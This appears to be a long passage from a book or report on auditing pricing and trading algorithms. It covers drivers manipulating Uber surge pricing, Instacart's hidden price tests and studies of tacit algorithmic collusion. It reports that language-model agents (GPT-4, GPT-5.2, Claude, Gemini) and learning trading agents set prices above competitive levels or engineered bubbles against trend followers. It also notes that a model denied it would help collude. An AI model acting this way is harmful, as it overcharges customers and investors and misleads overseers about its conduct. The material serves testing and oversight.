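Once people know how a pricing rule works, they can exploit it. Eisen found that anyone could predict the booksellers' prices to five significant digits, and began discussing with colleagues how to take advantage of this. Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, went beyond discussion and exploited the apps' pricing.

In 2019 WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges* reported that 120 to 150 drivers gathered in the airport's waiting area each evening. Several times a night they all switched off their apps for a minute or two. The pricing program detected no drivers and raised the fare, and the drivers then switched their apps back on to collect it. One driver told WJLA that the surge added $10, $12 or sometimes $19 (Youn and Theodorou, 2019, *Lyft says drivers tampering with surge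 pricing could be booted*). The drivers said their pay had become too low to cover their expenses.

Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, explain why this can pay. In their simplest model, two drivers compete for a limited number of passengers. Suppose there are 1.5 passengers on average and a ride normally costs $20. The fare rises to $28 if one driver switches off and to $44 if both do. Drivers who switched off return before the program reacts and take any remaining passengers at the higher fare. One driver's expected earnings are then:

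| | Other driver stays on | Other driver switches off |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on | $15 | $28 |
| Switch off | $14 | $33 |

A driver who switches off alone loses a dollar. If both drivers switch off, each earns more than twice as much as if both had stayed on. They only need to trust each other, which is easier for people who wait in the same car park every night. With 1.8 passengers instead of 1.5, a driver earns more by switching off, whatever the other driver does.

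Schröder and colleagues looked for the practice in about 28 million Uber fare estimates that they recorded in June 2019, covering 137 routes in 59 urban areas. At Reagan National, fares jumped repeatedly between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m. The jumps had no apparent relation to the number of seats on arriving planes, which the researchers used as a measure of demand. Together with the drivers' own accounts, this is fairly strong evidence of the practice at that airport.

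Evidence from other cities is weaker. Fares followed a similar pattern on routes in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai, but the researchers could not see which drivers were logged in, and they do not claim that drivers caused every jump. According to the University of Warwick, another team interviewed drivers in New York and London and read 1,012 posts on a drivers' forum, where one wrote, "Guys stay logged off until surge." That shows drivers elsewhere tried to organise group log-offs, but not how often they succeeded. Uber told ABC News that the behaviour was not widespread. Lior Zalmanson, a researcher who studies such drivers, said only the company could detect it with near certainty (Youn and Theodorou).

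Surge pricing depends on the number of available drivers, which the program estimated by counting those logged in. Drivers could easily change that count. The airline's forecasting method had a similar flaw because it treated high-fare sales as high-fare demand, although the airline's customers were not trying to mislead anyone.

Uber responded by limiting the surge at Reagan National. In the two-driver example, limiting the surge to $6 would make staying on the better choice whatever the other driver did. But Schröder and colleagues recorded their data after Uber imposed its limit, and the jumps continued, all to the same height. They warn that where high fares drive many passengers away, a limit can even encourage drivers to log off to raise the surge. A more direct fix would be to keep counting drivers as available for several minutes after they log off. Drivers could still raise the fare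 by staying off longer, but they would miss more passengers while they waited.

### Instacart's price tests

Instacart is an American company that delivers groceries from other firms' shops. Quartz reports that it bought the pricing company Eversight in 2022 and began offering price tests to retailers the next year, and that ten retailers took part. In these tests, different customers saw different prices for the same item. Instacart advertised that the software could raise a grocer's sales by 1 to 3 per cent, and told retailers that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment".

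Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports a September 2025 test in which volunteers filled identical baskets at the same moment. Of the 437 people who sent in prices, 193 supplied complete enough records to use. Their records showed more than one price for 74 per cent of items, and as many as five for some. Where prices differed, the highest was on average 13 per cent above the lowest, and up to 23 per cent above it for a few products. Basket totals varied by about 7 per cent.

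The study estimates that such differences could cost a family of four $1,200 a year. Instacart called this figure completely wrong because the tests were short and assigned prices at random. The company is right, since a family would lose $1,200 only if it got the highest prices all year and its neighbours always got the lowest. The study also found that shoppers' age, race, gender, income and use of Instacart did not explain what they were charged, which supports the company's claim that it did not use personal data to set these prices.

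Instacart nevertheless stopped the tests on 22 December, less than two weeks after the study appeared, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). The company repeated that the tests had involved no personal data, but said it was ending them because they had left some people questioning its prices, which was "not okay" for a company that depends on trust. Besides customers' anger, Instacart already faced a bill in Congress that proposed to ban some individualised prices.

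The tests were a sound way to measure how sales respond to a price, but not how customers would respond to the tests themselves, because customers did not know about them. This is a serious problem for anyone who follows the earlier advice to vary prices on purpose. It is safer to vary prices between shops or between weeks, so that everyone in the same shop at the same time pays the same. Instacart still allows retailers to charge different prices in different shops. The results will be less precise because shops differ in other ways, so the owner may need more shops or a longer trial.

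People also react to pricing rules that do not exist. Social media posts have falsely claimed that Walmart's new electronic price labels scan shoppers' faces or phones to set individual prices, according to AsiaOne's *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools* (2026). Researchers who followed one grocery chain found "virtually no surge pricing" after it installed such labels. Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, has answered with an easily remembered rule: "We price the product, not the person." If a company keeps its pricing rule secret, customers may assume the rule is worse than it is.

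### Limits, alerts and an open trial

The owner should give every pricing program a floor and a ceiling, with the ceiling based on completed sales. A ceiling based on other sellers' asking prices would have risen along with the price of the fly book. For many goods, a reasonable starting ceiling is one and a half times the highest price paid in the past year, which can rise only when somebody pays more. For an item with no recent sales, the owner can use the price of similar items or used copies, and require a person to approve anything much higher. The floor should cover the cost of replacing and shipping the item.

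One seller can end a price spiral by capping its own price. If profnath had refused to charge more than $150, bordeebook would have stopped at $190.59. If a seller doesn't have the item in stock, its program should withdraw the listing at the cap instead of holding the price there, because the seller might have to buy the item for more than its customer has paid.

The program should also alert the owner when a price has risen by, say, 25 per cent since the item last sold. In the textbook case, that alert would have gone off in the first round. Goods that sell once or twice a year will produce some false alarms, but each takes only a minute to check. Neither the ceiling nor the alert will catch the steadier high prices that some learning algorithms reach, because buyers pay them.

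The alert would not have helped in Sydney either, where people kept ordering rides as the fare rose. A service like this needs a cap on the price until someone finds out why demand has jumped. Uber's program could have stopped at twice the normal fare, for example, and called an employee authorized to suspend surge pricing at any hour. If more drivers are needed in the meantime, the company can pay them extra without charging passengers for it.

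To detect manipulation, the owner should compare the program's measure of supply or demand with one that the people involved can't easily change, such as the number of passengers landing at an airport. If fares jump when no more passengers than usual have landed and dozens of drivers have just logged off together, the program should ignore the shortage. Before launch, the owner can explain the pricing rule to a few drivers, sellers or customers and pay them for every way they find to profit from it.

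The last part of the check is to find out how people react once they know the rule. The owner should describe it in one or two plain sentences and ask customers whether it is fair, as Kahneman and colleagues did, with different people judging different versions. Customers may accept a discount at quiet times but reject a surcharge at busy times, even if the resulting prices are identical. If the company would be embarrassed to publish the description, it should change the rule before going further.

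Since people don't always do what they say in surveys, the company should then run a trial. It can use the new rule in several towns, display it where customers will see it, and keep the old prices in similar towns. It should count how many customers in each group come back over the next few months, and subtract the profit lost on customers who don't return from what the new prices earned.

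## Testing whether learning algorithms push prices above the competitive level

Programs that learn by trial and error and never communicate may produce the steady high prices that a ceiling can't catch. *Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021) showed that two sellers' programs can end up at the monopoly price when each sets prices as if its seller were the only one in the market.

### How ignoring a rival raises prices

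In their main example, each seller sells an average of

0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6q

units, where p is its own price and q is its rival's. The product costs nothing to make. If a seller raises its price by 0.10 and the rival does nothing, the seller loses 0.09 units of sales and the rival gains 0.06.

A seller who knew this formula and expected q not to change would charge (0.48 + 0.6q)/1.8. Both sellers can do this at once only if each charges 0.4, the competitive price. A single owner of both would charge 0.8, the monopoly price.

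The programs don't know the formula, and they leave q out. Suppose each one fits a straight line to its own past prices and sales. The slope it finds depends on what the rival's price was doing at the time. Let k be the average rise in the rival's price when the seller's own price rises by 1. The program then estimates that each unit of price reduces sales by

0.9 − 0.6k

If the two prices are unrelated, k is 0 and the estimate is correct. If they always move together, k is 1. A price rise of 0.10 then lowers the seller's sales by 0.09 units, but the rival's matching rise adds back 0.06, so the program records a fall of only 0.03. It fits the line 0.48 − 0.3p, which makes customers seem much less sensitive to price than they are, and charges 0.48/(2 × 0.3) = 0.8. Hansen and colleagues work through these two extremes in an appendix. When k is between 0 and 1 and is the same for both sellers,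 they settle at a price of 0.48/(1.2 − 0.6k), which is 0.53 when k is a half.

The sellers underestimate how many customers a price rise will drive away. The paper's abstract says that they "overestimate own price sensitivity", which sounds like the opposite, but the appendix treats the slope as a negative number, so −0.3 counts as higher than −0.9.

The mistake is easiest to see if the sellers can charge only 0.4 or 0.8. One seller's revenue is then:

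| Seller's own price | Rival charges 0.4 | Rival charges 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.144 | 0.240 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.192 |

The seller earns more at 0.4 than at 0.8, whatever the rival charges. But if the two sellers' prices always match, the programs' data include only revenues of 0.144 at 0.4 and 0.192 at 0.8, so 0.8 looks better.

### Why the prices move together

Hansen and colleagues used a common learning method called upper confidence bound, or UCB. In its simplest form, the program gives each price a score:

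average profit so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of periods so far and n is the number of times the program has tried that price. The second term is a bonus for prices with few trials. The program charges whichever price has the highest score, and chooses at random only to break a tie.

Suppose sales don't vary randomly and the programs can charge only the two prices in the table. Each program tries each price once in the first two periods. If they try them in the same order, both record 0.144 for the low price and 0.192 for the high one. If they try them in opposite orders, both record 0.240 for the low price and 0 for the high one. Either way, the two programs have identical records, so they choose the same price as each other from the third period on. Hansen and colleagues prove that both programs then charge the high price almost all the time.

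Random variation in sales can break this link, because it gives the two programs different records. The researchers simulated 500 pairs of sellers at each of several noise levels, with 91 possible prices and 2 million periods, and looked at the last thousand:

| Strength of signal relative to noise | Median price | Pairs whose prices were within 0.01 of each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3% |
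| 0.4 | 0.48 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 25% |
| 2.5 | 0.70 | 54% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 69% |

More precise price experiments therefore led to higher prices. When the programs instead chose a price at random in 1 per cent of periods, the median stayed at 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level. When one seller used UCB and the other copied its price, the median was between 0.65 and 0.80. A price-matching rule can thus mislead both the rival's program and the seller who uses the rule.

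### How general the mistake is

Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015) studied sellers who leave out their rivals before Hansen and colleagues did. In *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*, they analysed two sellers who each fit a straight line to their own sales, and found that the outcome depends on what the sellers already know. Prices converge to the competitive price if the sellers know the line's true slope and estimate only its starting level, but to the monopoly price if they know the starting level and estimate only the slope. In the example above, a seller who is sure that the line starts at 0.48 can account for the rival's effect on sales only by making the slope too shallow. If the sellers estimate both numbers, prices can settle at many different levels, some of them below the competitive price, depending on where they start.

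That last result shows which prices are possible, and *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, by Baek, Farias and Wu, examines which are likely. The sellers in their model begin with independent random prices, then repeatedly fit a line to their own records and use it to set their prices. If both start below the competitive price, they raise their prices at about the same time. Because the prices rise together, each seller underestimates how strongly customers respond to its price and raises it too far. If both start well above the competitive price, their prices fall together and stop falling too soon.

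In one example, the competitive price is 0.67 and the monopoly price is 1. If the sellers vary their early prices only slightly, a pair that starts at around 0.75 stays there, while a pair that starts at around 0.50 ends up near 1. Low starting prices therefore don't prevent high final prices. When the sellers vary their early prices more, the final price is closer to the competitive level. The outcome also depends on chance. Of 2,500 simulated pairs that started at 0.66, about a quarter stayed near the competitive price and the rest finished close to the monopoly price.

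Baek and her co-authors also simulated 801 rental homes with features and rents taken from Boston data. For most starting points, the median rent rose above its competitive level, and in the runs that tracked timing it did so within five rounds of pricing. The simulation takes actual rents as the competitive benchmark and has every landlord use the same kind of program, so it doesn't show that Boston's landlords overcharge.

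Other researchers have found less risk of high prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2024) tested several popular methods that record the profit from each price without estimating demand. Most reached the competitive price. Prices stayed above that level only when every seller used the same version of certain methods, such as upper confidence bound (UCB), and the effect shrank with more than three sellers. When sellers used different methods, prices quickly became competitive.

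Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) reach a compatible result in *The Illusion of Collusion* for two sellers who choose between a high and a low price. Programs with no randomness always end up at the high price. Programs that keep making some random choices don't do so in the long run, and those whose randomness fades sometimes do. A lone seller would prefer randomness that fades, since every random price after the best one is known costs money. A test with one seller can therefore favor a design that is more likely to lead to high prices when two sellers compete.

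Bichler and colleagues' results are reassuring for the methods they tested, but many firms estimate a demand curve and use it to set prices, as Baek's sellers do. An owner needs to find out which kind of program the supplier is selling.

### Learning too little before settling down

In *Collusion by mistake*, Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) attribute high prices to programs that stop experimenting too early. The programs they studied use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program continually updates its estimate of each action's value and usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

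The two-price table shows how such programs can get stuck at the higher price. Suppose both have charged 0.8 for some time and estimate that it earns them 0.192 each. Their estimates for 0.4 come from periods when both charged it and earned 0.144. If one program tries 0.4 alone, it earns 0.240 and may learn that undercutting is more profitable. But if both have almost stopped trying other prices, they can keep charging 0.8 without learning this.

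Abada and colleagues prove that their programs don't learn to cooperate if they keep experimenting at a constant rate, but can fail to learn to compete if their rate of experimenting falls too quickly. In simulations of sellers who choose quantities, they compared programs that were still experimenting 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent of the time at the end of training, and found that those that experimented more cooperated less. More sophisticated programs also earned more than Q-learning when the two competed, so a seller acting alone has a reason to abandon Q-learning. The researchers suggest that firms' choice of an overly simple program might itself be a sign of tacit collusion.

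### Programs that punish price cuts

A program that can see its rival's prices may learn to respond to them, and prices can then stay high without any mistake about customers. In the two-price table, a seller who cuts from 0.8 to 0.4 while its rival stays at 0.8 gains 0.048 in that period. If the rival then cuts too, each earns 0.144 instead of 0.192, so the first seller loses 0.048 in each period that both prices stay low. One period of retaliation cancels the gain, and two make the cut a loss. A seller who correctly expects this retaliation keeps its price high.

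The best-known demonstration is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two Q-learning programs repeatedly set prices for similar products that cost 1 to make. At prices p and q, the first seller's share of potential customers is

e^(4(2−p)) / (e^(4(2−p)) + e^(4(2−q)) + 1)

The 1 at the end stands for people who buy from neither seller. The competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. The programs could base each price on the previous ones, and nobody told them to cooperate. After long training, they charged more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other retaliated, less and less strongly over several periods.

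Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, also finds that Q-learning programs learn to punish price cuts. The most successful ones repeat their last choice after a good result and change it after a bad one. When people play against the programs, the outcomes vary greatly because people follow many different strategies. A program's owner can't assume that a price pattern seen in tests between programs will hold against a human rival.

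Critics doubt that Q-learning would push prices above the competitive level in a real market. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* notes that the result requires careful tuning of what the program remembers, how much it values future profit and how often it experiments. Bichler and colleagues report that *Artificial Collusion*, by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, examines how Q-learning works and finds no immediate reason to expect it to collude easily. Eschenbaum and co-authors found that cooperation broke down when they put trained programs in a market different from the one used for training. Bichler and colleagues add that Q-learning needs a lot of training and adapts slowly, and that there is no evidence that it is widely used in pricing.

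These objections weaken the case that firms' programs are already colluding in this way. They matter less to someone testing a product, because the supplier may have trained the program against copies of itself for a long time.

Prices can end up above the competitive level even when no seller threatens to retaliate. Suppose one seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns about as much as the best single price would have earned against the same rival prices. Theorists have proved that if the other seller does roughly the best it can against that algorithm, prices end up above the competitive level. The second seller can do this without reacting to the first one's prices, so a regulator or auditor looking for retaliation would find none.

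### Language models as price setters

Large language models don't need the long training that makes Q-learning impractical. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Before setting its price in each of 300 periods, each copy received the prices of the previous 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. The instructions were to seek the highest long-run profit and did not mention cooperating, and the copies could not exchange messages.

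The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, which differed in a sentence that few managers would question, in 21 runs each. One version included an instruction not to take actions that "undermine profitability", and the other a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive 1.47. With the reminder, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods. With the profitability instruction, they were higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profit came close to the monopoly level.

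The researchers also told the model to prefer early profits to later ones. Theory suggests this should make undercutting more attractive, but the average price was still 1.69.

The models' notes partly explain their prices. When Fish and colleagues replaced the notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the next price was 0.039 higher on average. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Both differences are small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices.

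The models also tended to follow each other's price changes, which Fish and colleagues interpreted as consistent with reward and punishment, but the reaction was weak. Even with the instructions that produced the highest prices, a model lowered its next price by only about 0.01 after a rival cut its price by 0.10. If the rival kept its price down, the model's reduction eventually reached about 0.02.

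The demand formula implies that undercutting would be profitable if rivals responded this weakly. On the researchers' scale, two sellers at the monopoly price of 1.92 earn about 34 each. A seller that cut its price to 1.66 would earn about 41 if the other stayed at 1.92, and about 39 if the other came down to 1.87, which is roughly the response that the estimates imply. When Fish and colleagues paired the two sets of instructions, the model with the reminder about undercutting did charge less and earn more. The averages may hide stronger reactions to large cuts, but this evidence suggests that the models were partly deterred from undercutting by the prospect of price wars that their rivals would not have fought.

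GPT-5.2 also set prices above the competitive level when Fish and colleagues repeated the test in February 2026, using the instructions that had led to the highest prices. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72. Profits averaged 27.2 per seller, compared with 22.3 at the competitive price and 33.8 at the monopoly price. A follow-up study by the same researchers and others found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in models from Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini series. The tendency also appears in auctions. GPT-4 bidders often bid well below an item's value when their instructions stressed that lower bids mean lower payments. They kept an average of 11.5 per cent of that value as profit, compared with 0.6 per cent when the instructions stressed that higher bids win more often.

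All these markets have two sellers and stable demand, which makes them much simpler than a real one. But Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the companies already starting to use generative AI for pricing. Asking the model about its intentions is not a useful check. In October 2024, the researchers got a reply from GPT-4 that it would not help a seller collude.

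### Evidence from real markets

The strongest field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) compared stations before and after they seemed to adopt it. In local markets with two stations, profit margins rose by 28 per cent when both adopted the software but did not change when only one did. Better forecasts of demand should have helped a single adopter too, so the result suggests that the software weakened competition between the stations.

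The researchers did not know which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. They also could not tell from higher margins whether the programs punished price cuts, misread demand or did something else. Douglas and colleagues point to another study of petrol stations, by Byrne and de Roos, in which firms learned to coordinate, though the case did not expressly involve algorithms.

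Hansen and colleagues looked for signs of their mechanism in prices that other researchers had collected from Amazon every 25 minutes in 2014 and 2015. For each of 830 products, they measured the correlation between the two most prominent sellers' prices. It was usually close to 0 or close to 1, as in the simulations. For products with the steadiest demand, judged by how regularly new reviews arrived, the two sellers' prices tended to be more closely correlated, and they were also higher relative to other sellers' prices.

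This fits the theory, but a shared supplier could also produce linked prices. Hansen and colleagues could not see the sellers' costs, sales or software, and they don't claim that their mechanism caused the pattern. Across all the products, the two main sellers typically charged about a dollar less than the average of the others, so the data don't simply show high prices.

Another weakness of most of the theoretical models, including the one by Hansen and colleagues, is that they assume demand never changes. This rules out customers who wait for a lower price, stock up when they see one or gradually learn what they like. If customers slowly find substitutes, a high price may seem safe for months and then lose the seller much of its business. The simulations show how pricing programs can affect each other, but they are a poor guide to where prices will settle when customers adapt.

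### Who pays for the mistake

Hansen's sellers make more money when they misjudge their customers, unlike the airline in the earlier example, which lost money that way. Each seller earns 0.192 at the monopoly price, a third more than the 0.144 it earns at the competitive price. Customers pay twice as much and buy a third less.

The usual warning signs are therefore missing, because profits are good and the program's sales forecasts are accurate as long as the two prices keep moving together. Hansen and colleagues note that firms may even have a joint incentive to be "willfully misspecified", since both would earn less with a better model.

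Each seller could still earn more by cutting its price alone. If one charged 0.53 while the other stayed at 0.8, it would earn 0.256, a third more than when both charge 0.8, and its rival would earn 0.064. The first seller to correct the mistake therefore gains, at least until its rival responds. An owner who ignores the problem risks being undercut and may also face legal trouble over the high price.

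Comparing profit with a forecast or with last year's figure can reveal a pricing error that costs the algorithm's owner money. To find an error that costs customers money, the owner has to compare the price with an estimate of the competitive price. Making that estimate requires knowing how customers respond when only one seller changes its price.

### Varying prices independently of rivals

Before launch, the owner can run the program in a simulated market where the competitive and monopoly prices are known. A simple score is

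(average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

which is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. GPT-5.2's average of 1.79 scores about 0.7. The program should face copies of itself, other learning programs and a seller with a fixed price. As in the airline check, the runs should include low and high starting points and customers who wait for discounts. Some should also have very little noise, because that is where UCB did worst. With a language model, the owner should use the exact instructions planned for the real system, and repeat the test after any change to the wording or the model.

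If the score is high, the owner should make one simulated seller undercut the others. If that seller earns more and its rivals don't react, the programs have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. If the rivals quickly cut their prices and later raise them again, the programs have learned to punish undercutting.

In a real market, nobody knows the demand formula, and old sales records may not be enough to work it out. If the owner's price and the rival's price have always moved together, adding the rival's price to the model doesn't help. The records contain no case where one price changed without the other, so the owner has to create such cases.

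The owner should use a random number generator to schedule price changes in advance, so that they don't depend on demand, rivals' prices or the program's own recommendations. For example, each shop could charge the usual price, 10 per cent less or 10 per cent more for a few weeks at a time. Everyone in the same shop then pays the same price, which avoids the objections to Instacart's tests. The owner should record rivals' prices every day and estimate demand again using only the sales made during this test.

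Suppose both of Hansen's sellers charge 0.8 and one cuts its price to 0.7. Its program predicts that sales will rise from 0.24 to 0.27 and revenue will fall slightly, from 0.192 to 0.189. If the rival stays at 0.8, sales actually rise to 0.33 and revenue to 0.231. A price cut of an eighth is enough to show the program's error, though a real test would need many repetitions to separate this difference from ordinary variation in sales.

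If sales respond more strongly than the program predicted and rivals do nothing, the owner should replace the program's demand estimate with the new one. If sales respond strongly but rivals soon follow each cut, the short-term estimate will overstate what a lasting cut would earn. The owner should then keep some shops at the lower price for months and check whether the program has been reacting to rivals in the same way. If sales respond about as predicted and rivals' prices do not move with the test, the demand estimate is probably sound and the high price has some other cause.

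The owner should keep some independent variation in prices after the test. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* discusses two other papers from 2026 in which sellers also left rivals out of their models but kept making small, independent random changes to their prices. Those changes alone brought prices to the competitive level. Prices rose above it only when the sellers' experiments were correlated or when sellers imitated each other. The owner should therefore ask whether rivals buy their software from the same supplier and whether that supplier runs everyone's price tests on the same schedule.

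## Testing learning agents in financial markets

The execution algorithm that sold 75,000 futures contracts in 2010 followed a written rule, which its owner could have read and questioned beforehand. A program that learns to trade has no such rule, because it finds a strategy by trial and error after its designers decide what to reward, usually profit. Its owner can learn what the strategy assumes about other traders only by watching the program trade. How it trades also depends on who else is in the market, including other programs that may be learning at the same time.

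Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, note that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning. They built a simulated market to see what happens when several learning programs trade on the same information.

### The simulated market

In each period, traders buy and sell a new asset, such as an option about to expire, whose true value becomes public when the period ends. Informed speculators know that value in advance. Noise traders buy or sell for reasons unrelated to it. A third group, which Dou and colleagues call information-insensitive investors, considers only the asset's long-run average value, selling when the price is above it and buying when the price is below. A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, but not who placed them. It sets a price that keeps its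 own holdings small and stays close to the true value.

If a speculator buys x contracts at price p and the true value is v, it earns (v − p) · x. Buying more raises p, which reduces everyone's profit per contract. Suppose the average value is $100, two speculators know that it is $112 this time, and every ten contracts they buy raise the price by $1. In this simplified version, without noise, one speculator earns:

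| | Other buys 30 | Other buys 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 30 | $180 | $150 |
| Buy 40 | $200 | $160 |

If the speculators compete, each buys 40 and the price reaches $108. They would earn the most together by buying 30 each, which raises the price to only $106. Speculators can therefore increase their combined profit by all trading less, much as shops can by all charging more. Trading less also leaves the price further from the true value of $112 and raises the total loss of the investors who sell to them from $320 to $360.

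Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs. Each program keeps a table of estimates, Q(s,x), for how much an order x is worth in a situation s, which consists of the last price, the last true value and the present one. After each trade it updates one entry:

new Q(s,x) = (1 − α) · old Q(s,x) + α · [profit + ρ · highest Q in the next situation]

Here α is the weight on the latest experience and ρ is the weight on future profit. Each program also places some random orders, which become rarer over time. The programs exchange no messages and have no information about whom they are trading against. They still earned more than the competitive profit in a wide range of simulated markets.

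### Learned punishment

When there is little noise trading, speculators can tell from the price what the others did. In the example, the price reaches $106 if both buy 30 contracts and $107 if one of them buys 40. A program can respond to the higher price by buying 40 next time. As with the price cuts in the previous section, two rounds of this retaliation turn the gain of the speculator who first bought 40 into a loss.

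The programs learn this response on their own. Early in training, they find that large orders pay well, because the other programs often trade at random. Once they all place large orders, their profits fall, and they lower their estimates of what large orders earn. By occasionally placing random orders, they then learn that small orders pay better after the price has moved only moderately. They all start placing small orders in that situation, which keeps price moves moderate, so the situation recurs. After a large price move, large orders still look best, so the programs return to them for a while, which in effect punishes a speculator that has just traded too much.

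If noise traders typically buy or sell 100 contracts, they move the price by $10 either way, and nobody can detect a difference of $1. Dou and colleagues prove that cooperation based on punishment is impossible when noise is high enough. It is also impossible when there are too few information-insensitive investors, because the market maker then sets the price mainly by working out the true value from the orders it receives. Speculators therefore have to trade cautiously anyway to protect their information, and the price gives them too little information about what each of them did.

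In a 2024 draft, Dou and colleagues point out a paradox in this result. Informative prices help the programs detect each other's trades and so cooperate, but their cooperation makes prices less informative. If regulators improve price accuracy in such a market, this cooperation may undo part of the benefit.

### "Artificial stupidity"

Profits also stay high in very noisy markets, where the programs can't punish each other. The researchers attribute this to "artificial stupidity", a shared learning error that makes the programs trade too cautiously.

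Suppose one program buys 40 contracts while the other buys 30, and the first program correctly estimates that its order earns $200 on average. For simplicity, let α be 0.1 and ignore future profit. If noise traders buy 100 contracts, the price rises to $117 and the program loses $200. Its estimate falls to $160, below its $180 estimate for buying 30, so it switches to the smaller order and stops collecting evidence about the larger one. If noise traders instead sell 100 contracts, the program earns $600 and its estimate rises to $240. It then keeps buying 40, and later results bring the estimate back towards $200.

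Errors caused by bad luck therefore persist in the estimates after those caused by good luck have faded. Noise changes the profit from small orders less, so over many rounds the programs abandon large orders more often than small ones. A program that made this mistake alone would lose money to its rivals. When they all make it, each earns more than it would by competing, much like the sellers who left their rivals out of their demand estimates.

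Whether a market is noisy enough for this error, or quiet enough for punishment, matters a great deal. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, reports that the simulated programs earned supra-competitive profits at low and high levels of noise but not in between. The two causes also respond differently to changes in the market, which gives a tester a way to tell them apart:

| Change in the simulated market | Effect if programs punish each other | Effect if they share a learning error |
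|---|---|---|
| Fewer speculators | Higher profits relative to competition | Higher profits relative to competition |
| Less noise trading | Higher | Lower |
| More weight on future profit | Higher | Little change |

The punishment and the learning error both make the market less liquid and its prices less accurate. Preventing the programs from seeing past prices might stop the punishment, but it wouldn't correct the learning error.

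Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling any of this collusion, since the researchers themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. The objection is reasonable as a point about language and law, but the name doesn't change the effect on other investors. Dou and colleagues define collusion by its results: profits above the competitive level, and a chance for each trader to gain briefly at the others' expense by deviating from the common strategy. They also accept that the learning error might not count as collusion under the definition used in earlier research on pricing.

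### Agents that exploit trend followers

The programs described so far only react to past results. Dou, Goldstein and Ji have since tested programs with a planning module, which predicts how a trade today will change the market later. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a simulated market that also contains positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Arbitrageurs trade against mistaken prices, but only up to a limit.

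In an example with invented prices, news raises an asset's value from $100 to $104. The informed agents buy together at an average of $103 and push the price to $106. An agent optimizing only its next trade would have stopped at $104. These agents continue because the rise attracts trend followers, who push the price to $110. The agents then sell to them at an average of $108, and the price returns to $104. The agents have made $5 a contract, and the trend followers have paid about $108 for something worth $104. The same plan works in reverse, when the agents push the price too low. Goldstein describes the end of such an episode as a "crash-like reversal".

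Coordinating this is harder than trading timidly together. Once the price is far above the asset's value, each agent has an incentive to sell before the others. And if no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish an agent that breaks the plan. In the simulations, the planning agents overcame both problems without communicating, by learning a more complicated set of reactions to prices. When trend following was strong, they settled on strategies that created bubbles and profited from their collapse, while programs without the planning module did not.

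These agents predict their counterparts correctly, so P(r|a) in the formula for expected payoff is correct. The harm comes from u(a,r), which includes the agent's profit but not everyone else's losses. Such a system would pass most of the checks described earlier, because its forecasts are accurate and its owner makes money. Trend followers would probably lose more if it predicted them even better. The owner therefore has to measure what happens to counterparts as well as prediction accuracy.

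The result depends on investors continuing to buy after prices rise. Real trend followers who kept losing might change their habits or run out of money, though new ones might replace them.

### Rational, manipulative and herd-following agents

A company might try to avoid these problems by giving its agent a cautious goal. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) compared three goals using hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies from March 2024 to February 2026. All the agents were rewarded for returns relative to risk. A "rational" agent was also penalized for volatile results and frequent trading, a "manipulator" received a bonus for trading often, and a "herd-follower" received a bonus for holding more after prices had risen. Each agent could hold nothing, a half position or a full position, and could move only one step an hour.

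The researchers counted the hours in which each strategy lost more than 2 per cent. Herd-followers had the most such hours, but in short runs, while manipulators had the fewest, but in the longest runs. Rational agents had the steadiest returns relative to risk where they traded. With one learning method, the rational agent learned to hold nothing in two of the three currencies, which kept its penalties low but achieved nothing useful.

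These results are weak evidence because they come from a single training run for each set-up. More importantly, the researchers trained each agent separately on recorded prices that its trades could not change, so the manipulative agents had no other traders to influence. The study compares strategies but can't show whether any of them would make a market safer.

Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, supplies what was missing with a mathematical model in which trades move prices:

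return = β · (direction of the last return) + news

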